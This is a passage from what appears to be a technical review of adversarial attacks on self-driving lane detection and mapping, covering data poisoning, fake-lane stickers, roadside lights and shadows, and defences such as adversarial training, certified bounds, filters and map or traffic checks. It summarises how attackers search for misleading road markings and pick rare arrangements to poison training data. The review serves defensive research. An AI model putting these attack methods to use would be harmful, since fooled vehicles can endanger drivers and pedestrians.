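If 3 correct clips and 27 poisoned ones show the same cone arrangement, 90% of the examples of that arrangement are poisoned, although the poisoned clips make up only 0.0027% of a million. With 3,000 correct clips, the poisoned share falls to 0.9%. Good coverage of ordinary cones would therefore reduce that share, but an attacker can choose an arrangement that hardly ever occurs, so that c, the number of correct clips, is close to zero.

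Lou and colleagues warn that a car misled by a roadside light could also upload its faulty map to a system from which other cars download, though they did not test this. Combining maps from many cars would correct random mistakes, but it would help less if the light dazzled every passing car in the same way, because most of the uploaded maps could then contain the same error.

### From a wrong map to a wrong path

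Jing and colleagues recorded a car driving in the oncoming lane, the outcome most people would care about. In the newer studies, by Lou and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, no car steered by the altered map, so none of the results comes from a closed-loop test. Both groups judged the effect on driving from planned paths. Lou and colleagues used their test car to collect images, then ran the mapping model on them.

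Many of the planning failures Lou and colleagues count would also be fairly harmless. When the straightening attack makes a turn unreachable, the car may only miss the turn. They point out that the car could brake or swerve if the turn vanished while it was already turning, which would be more dangerous. The early-turn attack, which more directly threatens a crash, worked in at most three of eight real scenes.

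Map accuracy is a poor guide to the danger. With the light, the early-turn attack lowered boundary accuracy by 2.7 points but raised the share of unsafe paths from 10% to 27%. The straightening attack, meant mainly to make the car miss a turn, lowered accuracy by 9 points. A small error in the wrong place can matter more than a large one elsewhere, so a study that reports only map scores could understate or overstate the danger.

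The choice of planning measure matters just as much. Wang and colleagues report that MIRAGE corrupted 96% of planned paths, but they count a path as corrupted if its planning cost rose at all. By that measure, the roadside panel corrupted 87% of paths when it was meant to add boundaries, even though the number of detected boundaries barely changed. Their stricter measures are more useful. When MIRAGE hid boundaries, 52% of paths crossed a road boundary, and 33% stopped more than 5 metres short or strayed more than 3.5 metres sideways.

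Map errors and driving can be only loosely connected in end-to-end models. Wang and colleagues took the images they had computed to mislead MapTR and gave them to VAD, an end-to-end model that also draws a map. The images meant to hide boundaries moved VAD's planned path by an average of 0.54 metres for MIRAGE and 0.46 metres for the pixel noise and the panel alike, although the noise had hidden 72% of the boundaries in MapTR's map and the panel only 19%. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has about 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so a shift of this size would usually leave it in its lane.

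Lou and colleagues got a much worse result with the same model, VAD. Its average planning error rose from 0.77 metres to about 3.7 metres, so the attacks must have moved the planned path by at least 2.9 metres on average. The team tested only asymmetric roads and appears to have aimed its attacks at VAD itself, which may explain much of the difference.

Their figures are also oddly uniform, with errors between 3.69 and 3.71 metres for all four combinations of light or panel with straightening or early turn, although the two aims call for different false roads. VAD may have failed to track the road at all, rather than following the map error that the attacker intended.

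An error in one image may also not become a driving error if the car waits for several frames to agree. Suppose a car changes course only after five frames in a row show the same false lane. If each frame had an independent 30% chance of showing it, all five would show it about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Requiring agreement works well against errors that flicker, but a sticker stays on the road, so if it misleads the model in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. The effect can still change as the car moves, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs fades once the car has passed the light or panel.

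Only repeated drives can show how these influences balance out. The useful quantity would be

added risk = (wrong-lane entries / passes) with the marking − (wrong-lane entries / passes) without it

The second term is necessary because driving systems also fail without an attacker, as MapTR did in more than a quarter of its planning tests on asymmetric roads. In the two Tesla experiments, cars actually entered the oncoming lane, but the number of passes was not published. The newer studies counted their trials carefully but measured only errors in maps and planned paths.

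## Why coverage of benign cases gives no guarantee against constructed inputs

Extra training on natural forks and merges seemed to help Lou and colleagues' mapping model against a bright light, but hardly at all against a printed panel. The 2,471 frames may have been too few, or any realistic amount of ordinary driving data may leave weaknesses that an attacker can find. General research on image recognition helps to choose between these explanations, though very little of it concerns roads.

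### Ordinary risk and robust risk

A test on recorded drives estimates a model's ordinary risk, which is its expected error on inputs as they occur:

ordinary risk = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, and E is the average over everything the car will meet. Robust risk is the expected error when someone may first alter each input in the worst permitted way:

robust risk = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

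B(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, such as all versions of the same road with up to three hand-sized stickers on it. The definition assumes that the right answer is the same for every version in the set.

Robust risk is measured on the worst version of each input that an attacker is allowed to produce. The attacker may leave the road unchanged, so robust risk is never lower than ordinary risk. But ordinary risk puts no upper limit on robust risk. A model's only mistake might be to report a fake lane whenever a particular pattern of three stickers is on the road. If that pattern appears by chance on one road in a billion, the ordinary risk is one in a billion. The robust risk is 100%, because an attacker can put the pattern on any road. More training data could lower the ordinary risk a thousandfold without changing the robust risk.

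*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits robust risk into ordinary risk and a "boundary error", the probability that the model gets an input right but a permitted change would make it wrong. Of the two classifiers in its example, the one with the fewest ordinary errors has a large robust error, while the one with the lowest robust error gives the same answer to every input. Similarly, a lane detector that always reported "no lane" would never be fooled by a fake lane, but it would also miss every real one. This conflict isn't inevitable. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a simple setting in which a classifier trained against attacks can still reach perfect accuracy on ordinary data.

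### One failure in a billion

A million random tests of the model above would have about a 0.1% chance of including the bad pattern. If the model passed them all, the developer could correctly conclude from the 3/n rule that it fails on fewer than about 3 in a million roads. That bound doesn't apply to roads or markings chosen by an attacker, because it assumes that roads are sampled at random as they occur.

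How quickly an attacker finds the pattern depends on the model's feedback. Suppose the pattern consists of 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a sticker in each square of a grid. That gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. If the model's confidence in a fake lane rises a little with each correct feature, the attacker can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that raise it, and find the pattern in 31 queries. If the confidence stays at zero until all 30 are correct, the attacker needs about half a billion tries on average. Neural networks usually give graded feedback, which made Jing and colleagues' automated search for markings possible. An attacker who has the weights can search even faster by calculating how to change all the features at once.

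Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial problem with known correct answers. A network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million random points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then moved points around their own sphere in small steps, in the direction that raised the loss, and found points that the network misclassified. On the inner sphere, the nearest misclassified point was on average 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

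A simpler network shows how this can happen. It squares each of a point's 500 coordinates (after a rotation), multiplies each square by a learned coefficient, and adds the results. If the total exceeds 1, it classifies the point as being on the outer sphere. It classifies every point correctly only if all the coefficients lie between about 0.59 and 1. Suppose half are 1.2 and half are 0.4, all outside this range. A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all the coordinates, so its total is near the average coefficient, 0.8, and the network classifies it correctly. But an inner-sphere point that lies entirely along a coordinate with coefficient 1.2 has a total of 1.2, so the network misclassifies it.

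When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients came out wrong, yet they estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. At that rate, a fleet that collected 10 million clips a day would encounter one failure about every 27 billion years on average. They also started the network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps their search could find errors again, because lowering the average loss does not require every coefficient to stay in range.

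In the same experiment, enough ordinary data did remove the weakness for the simpler network, whose form suited the problem exactly. Trained on an unlimited supply of fresh random points, it learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no errors left to find.

Search also finds failures in a setting closer to driving. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for tracks on which a trained driving program would hit a wall in a simulator. Random testing needed a median of 1,000 runs to find such a track. Their method needed 5, because it first learned from the program's earlier, weaker versions which tracks were likely to cause a crash. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, the medians were 110,000 and 33. The method assumes that the weaker versions' failures are related to those of the finished program. All the failures occurred on tracks or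 from starting positions that the simulator could have drawn at random, so a developer can use the same search before release.

### When examples could cover everything

Coverage would give a guarantee under two conditions. Every possible input would have to lie close to a training example with the same right answer, and the model's output would have to change slowly between them. In symbols, the second condition is

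|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L limits how fast the output can change. Say the model reports a lane when its confidence exceeds 0.5, its confidence is 0.1 on every training example without a lane, and moving a sticker by a centimetre changes the confidence by at most 0.1. Then no sticker within 4 centimetres of a position in the training data can produce a fake lane.

Constructed inputs are difficult to cover because there are so many of them. Three stickers, each with two position coordinates and an angle, plus one shared brightness, give ten variables. If each variable can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations for a single stretch of road. A fleet recording 10 million clips a day would need 1,000 days to cover them, even if every clip showed a new combination. With twenty values per variable, it would need about 2,800 years.

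Arbitrary changes to an image are far too numerous for training data to cover. The lane network that Tencent Keen Security Lab studied used camera pictures of 1,280 by 960 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible pictures would have about 370,000 digits. Most of them would look like static, and nobody could produce them with stickers, so the ten-dimensional count is closer to the real problem.

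The count applies to a method that relies only on closeness to training examples, and a model with better features can need far fewer examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows this on the two spheres. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically about 1.84 apart, but a random outer point and a random inner point are only about 1.64 apart, so a method that copies the answer of the nearest training example fails on the outer sphere. With well-chosen features, a modest number of examples gives a nearly perfect classifier, even under attack. A lane model that has learned that real lanes lead somewhere could perhaps reject most sticker patterns without training on them, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it learns this.

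Developers often try to teach such rules by augmentation, or training on altered copies of each image. *Generative Hints* (2025) points out that a model can follow the rule on the altered copies and break it on new images. It proposes adding a separate penalty for breaking the rule on unlabelled images from a generative model. This extends training to images that nobody recorded, but they are still only a sample, and an attacker can search outside it for inputs on which the model breaks the rule.

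### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples ordinary learning and adversarially robust learning each need in a simple model of data. Every input is a list of d numbers, which vary around an average list θ in one class and around −θ in the other. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the random variation in each number is up to about d^(1/4) times as large. When d is a million, the variation can be roughly 30 times the size of the entries of θ, so any single number is almost no help in identifying the class.

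Even so, one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a million weak clues add up. An attacker's small changes add up in the same way. A classifier built from one example has weights that are mostly noise, and an attacker who knows them can shift every number in the input by a small amount ε in the direction that does most harm. Leaving out constants, the signal adds up to d and the shifts add up to ε × d^(5/4), so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds about d^(−1/4), which is only a thirtieth of the signal in each number.

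Averaging n examples cuts the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. The number needed for robust learning then lies between two limits:

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed ε, the requirement grows roughly as √d, which is 1,000 when d is a million, while ordinary learning still needs one example. The lower limit holds for every learning method, however much computing power it uses.

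The upper limit is more favourable to coverage than the paper's title suggests. In this model, plain averaging over enough benign examples produces a robust classifier.

The model differs from a real road in several ways. Its attacker changes every number slightly, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels a lot. The lower limit applies to methods that must work for most possible θ, so a network designed with knowledge of roads might need less data. Real images may also be less noisy. If every number is either +1 or −1, the classifier can round its input first, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Rounding would work for fresh white paint on dark asphalt, but it could erase a worn line.

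Experiments on photographs agree qualitatively with the theory. A network trained on attacked versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified the training images almost perfectly, even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and 47% with one. On a much larger set of house-number photographs, accuracy under attack kept improving with more data long after ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

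The lower limit also holds when the whole environment shifts in the worst direction without anyone altering individual inputs. A company that moves into a new city could in principle face the same shortage of data as one under attack, though there is no reason to expect the city to differ in exactly the way that most degrades the model's performance.

### Faint lines and fake lanes

Real lines proved hard to hide from the Tesla's network, so Keen Security Lab ran the sticker test to see whether the network would also accept marks that weren't lines. The lab suspected that training on worn lines had made the network so good at finding them. If so, the same training may also have made fake lanes easier to create.

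A network that learns to read three faint dashes as the remains of a line could plausibly read three faint stickers the same way. The effect should depend on what else is in the training data. If the network also trains on tar strips, tyre marks and litter labelled "not a line", it has to use something other than faintness to tell them from worn lines, such as whether the dashes line up with paint further on.

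*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that augmentation often helps some classes much more than others, and that it can do further damage when the altered image no longer matches its label. For example, a developer who fades painted lines in software until they almost vanish, but keeps the label "line", in effect teaches the network that bare asphalt can be a line.

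A controlled comparison could settle the matter. The developer would train three copies of one network, with the same number of images and training steps:

- the first on roads with mostly intact lines
- the second with some of those images replaced by worn, broken and partly hidden lines
- the third with the same worn lines plus an equal number of stray marks labelled as not being lines

The developer would then run a fresh search for fake-lane markings against each copy, with the same number of queries, and record how often the search succeeds and how faint the markings can be. The developer would also test each copy on real worn lines. If fainter markings work on the second copy than on the first, training on worn lines makes fake lanes easier to create. If the third copy rejects the fainter markings and still detects worn lines, the cause is unbalanced coverage, which more data can fix.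 The test would have to be fairly large, because with a separate set of 100 scenes for each copy, a difference of up to 14 percentage points in the success rate could be chance.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

A more general theory covers both errors. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter and too invariant to changes that do (the output stays the same when it should change). A lane detector is too sensitive if it reports a lane because of three stickers, and too invariant if it still reports a line after a crew has ground it off.

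Training a network to resist small changes to its input can make it miss small changes that alter the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which handwritten digits were changed slightly so that people would read them as different digits. Each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where people did read the digit differently, an ordinary network agreed with the new reading 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never agreed with it.

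Another network came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. The proof was correct, but changes of that size can turn a 3 into a 5. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand within the limit, the network agreed with the human judges only 12% of the time.

B(x), the set of permitted changes, is hard to define. Counting changed pixels works poorly for roads, because turning an overhead green arrow into a red X changes very few pixels but reverses the right answer, while a bridge's shadow changes thousands and should make no difference. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the recognition task. A developer can still choose a narrow set, such as small stickers on open asphalt, but robustness to that set is not evidence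 of robustness to chalk or projected light.

They trace excessive invariance to tidy datasets, in which irrelevant features happen to predict the answer. In their digit set, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well and barely changes when the image is slightly altered, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Inferring one road edge from the other may be a similar shortcut, since most roads in the training data are symmetric.

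More varied training data partly remedies such shortcuts. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits slightly during training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than a network with no defence. All these results come from digits, the only images for which researchers could then train strongly robust networks, so the size of the effect on road images is unknown.

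### Errors under random noise

The best case for broad training comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that random and deliberate disturbances reveal the same errors, and that an attacker simply finds the nearest one. If a model's boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, its error rate μ under random noise of strength σ fixes the distance from the original image to the nearest error:

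distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. In a small photograph made of 3,072 numbers, the noise itself moves the image by about 5.5, so the attacker needs a change 24 times smaller than the random one. Ford and colleagues measured several image classifiers and found distances close to those the formula predicts.

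If the formula holds, a developer who lowers the error rate under random disturbance also pushes the nearest deliberate error further away. Training on noisy images did make their networks moderately harder to attack. The distance grows slowly, though:

| Error rate under noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
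| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10 million makes an attack less than three times as hard. Even the first reductions in error are difficult to achieve. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy photographs classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new ones.

A theorem about noisy images guarantees that errors lie no further away than this distance, but they could be closer. The agreement in the experiments was observed only for particular networks. A low error rate under noise is therefore necessary for this kind of robustness, but not sufficient.

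Training on noisy images can also make a model less accurate under other kinds of disturbance. It raised a large photo classifier's average accuracy on disturbed images from 45.0% to 52.6%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at altered contrast. Both conditions make lane lines harder to see, so a developer who added noisy images to the training data might lose accuracy where it matters most. The theory covers disturbances that spread over the whole image, and nobody has tested whether it predicts the effect of stickers.

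*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) shows how to turn a very accurate classifier into one with a provable limit on robust risk. For the two spheres, the limit holds only for smaller changes than the best possible classifier could withstand. The proof also depends on the added construction, so high accuracy alone still doesn't guarantee robustness.

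Recent work suggests that whether more data helps may depend on the attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit real statistical patterns in the data from those that don't, and proposes two tests for the first kind. A network trained on the attacked images, labelled with the answers the attacker wanted, should do fairly well on ordinary images. The attacks should also survive random alterations about as well as ordinary images do. Developers could apply both tests to fake-lane markings. Markings that pass probably exploit something that accompanies lanes in the training data, so adding examples that break the association might help. If the markings fail, developers have less reason to expect more natural data to help. The shadows and wet roads that Wang and colleagues generated showed that plausible scenes aren't safe either.

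### What an occasional attack adds

A missing guarantee matters less if hardly anyone attacks. If a share a of encounters involves a constructed input, then

total risk = (1 − a) × ordinary risk + a × risk under attack

If the ordinary risk of failure is 1 in 100,000 encounters and an attack that always succeeds appears in 1 encounter in 10 million, attacks add only about 1% to the total risk. A developer with a month for labelling should therefore spend it on roadworks.

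However, attackers can change that share. Someone who leaves stickers at a busy junction for a day raises it for every car that passes. Better coverage can also leave attacks responsible for a larger proportion of failures. If better data cut the ordinary risk to 1 in 100 million while attacks stayed as rare and as effective as before, attacks would cause ten times as many failures as all ordinary driving.

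## What other protections add: training on attacks, certified bounds, maps and traffic checks

Adding more clips of natural roads mainly lowers ordinary risk. A developer can lower robust risk directly by training the model on attacks or by proving that certain changes to an image cannot alter its output. Other protections leave the lane model unchanged and filter its input images, compare the lanes it detects with a map or traffic, or keep the car away from roads where it may fail.

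### Training on attacks

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary average loss with the average loss after an attack, and looks for the weights θ that make it smallest:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

As before, B(x) is the set of permitted versions of the road x. The training program alternates between searching for the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, with the weights fixed, and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with the original labels kept. In the usual search method, projected gradient descent, the program calculates which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, moves the result back inside B(x) if it falls outside, and repeats.

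Each search step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step search takes about 11 times as long. A lane model that normally trains in a week would need about 11 weeks. A search for stickers could take longer because it also has to try different positions on the road.

The formula takes the maximum over everything in B(x), but the program trains only on the worst version its search finds. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call adversarial training the most successful defence without a proof. They add that stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind, and that a developer can usually claim only that a particular attack found no error.

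On roads, the choice of the set B(x) matters at least as much as the quality of the search. A model trained against three white stickers may still follow chalk or projected light. But if the set is widened to include stickers long enough to pass for a temporary lane line, and the label stays "no lane", the network learns to ignore real temporary lines at roadworks.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies adversarial training to end-to-end driving models. A useful experiment for lane maps would be to repeat Lou and colleagues' fine-tuning with their printed panels added to the training frames, then test the retrained model against newly computed panels.

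### Proving that a small change cannot matter

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set can alter a model's output. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g with such a guarantee. To classify an image, g runs f on many copies, each with random noise of strength σ added to every pixel value, and outputs the most common answer.

Suppose f gives that answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a lane line at a certain spot, Cohen and colleagues prove that g's answer stays the same under any change smaller than

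R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from the previous section. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With more than two possible answers, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top answer's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

The proof compares two distributions of noisy images, one around the original image and one around the altered version. If the alteration is small compared with σ, they overlap so much that an answer the classifier gives for 99% of one must also be its answer for more than half of the other. Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error has the same form, but it only estimates that distance for an ordinary network, while for a smoothed classifier it gives a proven minimum.

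The guarantee covers only small changes. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. Changing one colour channel of one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, which is already outside the guarantee. A sticker that fills 20 by 20 pixels changes 1,200 colour values. If it brightens each by 0.5, the change has a size of about 17, which is 30 times R. Guaranteeing against that change with p still at 0.99 would take noise with a σ of about 7.4, several times the range from black to white.

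Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise, but this doesn't close the gap, because doubling the resolution quadruples the number of pixels inside the sticker and so doubles the size of the change.

The noise also lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a smoothed classifier with σ at 0.25 was correct about 67% of the time, and both correct and guaranteed within a radius of 0.5 about 49% of the time. For a radius of 3, the best setting gave 12% guaranteed accuracy and 44% ordinary accuracy.

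Nobody can run f on every possible noisy copy, so the program estimates p from a sample. The 3/n rule applies here too. If 300 noisy copies all produce the same answer, the developer can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. A car would have to run its network 6,000 times a second to get this guarantee for 20 frames a second. A developer can instead compute certificates before release, but those certificates cover only the images in the test set.

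Lane perception mostly outputs positions, not classes. *Detection as Regression* (2020) extends smoothing to numerical outputs by using a percentile of the noisy results, such as the median, instead of the average. If σ is 0.25, a change of size 0.25 can move the median position of a lane line no further than the 16th or 84th percentile of the original noisy positions. If those percentiles lie 15 centimetres either side of the median, no such change can shift the line by more than 15 centimetres. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses smoothing to guarantee bounds on a model's predictions of where people will go. A developer could plausibly do the same for a car's lane lines, but would still need another method for stickers, as *Detection as Regression* leaves patches to future work.

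### Certificates against patches

A patch certificate suits stickers better because it allows for any change to the pixels inside one small region, but none outside it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists several such methods, including PatchCleanser for image classifiers and ObjectSeeker for object detectors attacked with patches that hide objects.

PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a mask and runs the classifier on the rest. The developer chooses the masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it lies. If the classifier gives the right answer on the clean image under every pair of masks, no patch within the size limit can change the method's final answer. With 36 masks, checking one image takes 666 runs, 36 for single masks and 630 for pairs.

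*CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026) are newer methods that also use masks. *MRCert* cites certified defences for networks that label every pixel, the closest of the cited tasks to finding lane paint.

Several assumptions behind these certificates would fail on a road. Keen Security Lab's fake lane used three stickers at separate spots, and a certificate for one patch doesn't cover three. A light or a long shadow can change most of the image rather than one patch. A mask that hides a sticker also hides any real paint next to it. If a worn line has only a few dashes left, the mask may hide too much of it for the system to detect the lane, and the developer then gets no certificate for that road.

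The certified size limit is in pixels, and a sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches. If a 1-metre-wide object spans 100 pixels in the camera image at 10 metres, a 20-centimetre sticker spans 10 pixels at 20 metres and 40 at 5 metres. A certificate for patches up to 32 pixels wide would stop applying when the car was about 6 metres from the sticker.

### A certificate for steering

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) is closer to lane keeping. It uses the CARLA driving simulator and four small networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, two for a highway and two for an urban main road. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and under a low sun.

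At each of many positions along the road, they rendered the same view with and without fog and blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

Ghalan and colleagues then used bound propagation, which works through the network's weights layer by layer to calculate a range that contains the steering for every value of s. This range can be wider than the true one but never narrower. To keep it close to the true range, they divided s into 16 intervals and bounded the steering separately for each.

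They also worked out how much steering error a car can tolerate. An error of Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by approximately

y = v² · T² · Δδ / (2L)

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. The simulated car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. At 20 mph, with T set at 1.85 seconds, a lasting error of about 0.84 degrees uses all of it. At 70 mph the same formula allows an error only a twelfth as large.

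On the highway, the calculation agreed with simulated driving in all six combinations of network and bad conditions. On the main road, the more broadly trained network stayed in its lane in fog, at night and under a low sun, but Ghalan and colleagues could certify it only for the low sun. They had allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to change at every position in the most harmful way, which would not happen in a single drive.

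The clear-trained network shows why intermediate strengths matter. Under a low sun on the main road, its average steering error was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at 60% strength. A developer who calculated the error only at full strength would have wrongly certified a network that left its lane on every attempted lap. Those laps were at full strength, though, so the error at 60% can't by itself explain why the car left its lane. Ghalan and colleagues describe their evidence of failures between test cases as preliminary, and they have not yet tested driving at intermediate strengths.

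The certificates cover fog, darkness and low sun, but not altered markings. A developer could blend from a clean road to one with stickers in the same way to get a bound for that arrangement at every degree of faintness, but the bound would not cover the same stickers half a metre to the left. Each new direction of change makes the set larger and the bound looser. The computation required also grows with the size of the network, which is why Ghalan and colleagues kept their network small.

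### Filters and attack detectors

A filter alters the image before the lane model processes it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it, which removes isolated specks. JPEG compression discards fine detail. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise.

Wang and colleagues tried all three against MIRAGE, their search for misleading shadows and wet surfaces, and against two older attacks. They counted the road boundaries that MapTR detected, and the share a filter recovered is

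(count after filtering − count under attack) / (count without attack − count under attack)

For pixel noise and the median filter, this is (7.01 − 2.28) / (8.14 − 2.28), or 80.7%. Their counts give these shares:

| Filter | Pixel noise | Roadside panel | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 54.1% | 66.0% | 19.4% |
| Median filter | 80.7% | 86.5% | 35.7% |
| DiffPure | 80.4% | 84.0% | 32.6% |

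Filters work well against fine-grained patterns, but shadow edges and wet patches are large, smooth features that survive filtering much as real lane lines do. DiffPure removed about three quarters of MIRAGE's false boundaries, while the median filter removed less than a third.

Stronger filtering can erase real lane lines. A three-by-three-pixel median filter removes any line one pixel wide, because only three of the nine pixels in each block are bright, and a distant lane line can easily be that thin. An attacker who knows which filter a car uses can also run the search with the filter in place and keep only the patterns that survive it.

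*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) also found that such filters gave only limited protection. In that attack, sunlight passing through shaped screens beside the road casts bright patches that lane detectors wrongly detect as lane markings. The attack made a real car with a Comma 3X driver-assistance device leave its lane.

Detectors raise an alarm when an image looks wrong, without altering it. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments, so the network can detect when one camera's image is inconsistent with its neighbours' or with the previous frame. It was tested in CARLA against blur caused by sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and false objects added to the digital image.

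AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, in 0.16 milliseconds each. Of those samples, 1,780 were free of attacks, so by the 3/n rule the false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.17%, or about two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. Detectors also depend on what their training data covers. AD² was trained on the same three kinds of attack used in the test, while two methods that look for unusual images without training on attacks did much worse and detected none of the false objects.

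None of the three attacks involves road markings, and stickers on the road would probably be harder for AD² to detect, because all the cameras record a sticker in the right place and it stays there from frame to frame. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, compares an object detector's output with its output for an earlier frame, which works when a patch makes objects suddenly disappear. A fake lane may not cause a sudden change if it is detected as soon as that stretch of road comes into view.

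Sahu and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Wang and colleagues propose a more specific test that checks whether a shadow fits the position of the sun. This test might expose a painted shadow, but not one that a shaped screen casts in real sunlight.

### Evidence that does not come from the paint

A sticker attack is much harder if the car doesn't rely on markings alone. A stored map, overhead signals, the movement of other vehicles and data from the road authority can also help it determine lane direction.

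An HD map can store the direction of each lane for each hour of the week. Keen Security Lab thought this information would have let its Tesla ignore the stickers. To use this information, the car needs the correct time and must locate itself to well within a lane's width. *TF-Lane* (Xie, Xia and Yang, 2026), a study from the Chinese carmaker BYD, cites the high subscription costs and slow updates of HD maps as reasons to look for an alternative.

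Change detection compares the lanes stored in the map with those the car detects as it drives. It can reveal a newly coned-off lane, but comparing painted lines can't show that a reversible lane has changed direction, because the lines still match the map. To detect that change, the system has to compare directions of travel.

When the camera and the map disagree, the car must also determine which is wrong. If it always follows the camera, stickers can override the map, but always following the map will take it into new closures. It could slow down and use only lanes that both sources show as open. That works on a wide street, but contraflow roadworks may leave no such lane, because the correct path uses lanes the map shows as oncoming.

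Overhead signals are the most direct evidence, if the car can read them. With the camera described above, a signal half a metre wide spans 10 pixels at 50 metres, a distance a car at 54 km/h covers in just over three seconds. Recognising red Xs and green arrows in glare and rain also takes training examples, so the signal check still depends on training data coverage, but of signals instead of markings.

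Other vehicles show where people are driving and in which direction. Xie and colleagues add a module that feeds the tracks of up to 30 nearby road users, over the previous 20 frames, into an existing lane model. The module gives most weight to traffic within a 60-degree sector ahead and ignores gaps where a track was lost. It then combines the tracks with the image features. With this module, MapTR's mapping score on nuScenes rose from 51.5 to 55.6 out of 100. Its successor, MapTRv2, gained 1.3 points, and two models on OpenLane-V2 gained between one and two points.

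Much of this benefit seems to come from using traffic data in training. For LaneSegNet, one of the OpenLane-V2 models, the score rose from 33.0 to 35.0 with traffic data. When Xie and colleagues trained the model with traffic data but withheld it during the test, the score was still 34.3, so about two thirds of the gain remained. This helps accuracy, but it also suggests that live traffic has limited influence on the model's output. Xie and colleagues report no test on reversible lanes or under attack, so it is unknown whether a stream of oncoming cars would make the model reject a lane that looks open. They also took the tracks from the datasets' records, which should be cleaner than those a car produces while driving. They write that BYD has deployed the method, but they give no figures from the road.

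A road authority's data feed can report changes that no map could include in advance, such as the lane police in Hebei set up in 20 minutes. The feed helps only if someone updates it promptly, the car has a connection, and the message identifies the right lane. The car should also verify the sender, because one forged notice of a closure or opening could mislead every car that receives it.

### One reversible lane and four checks

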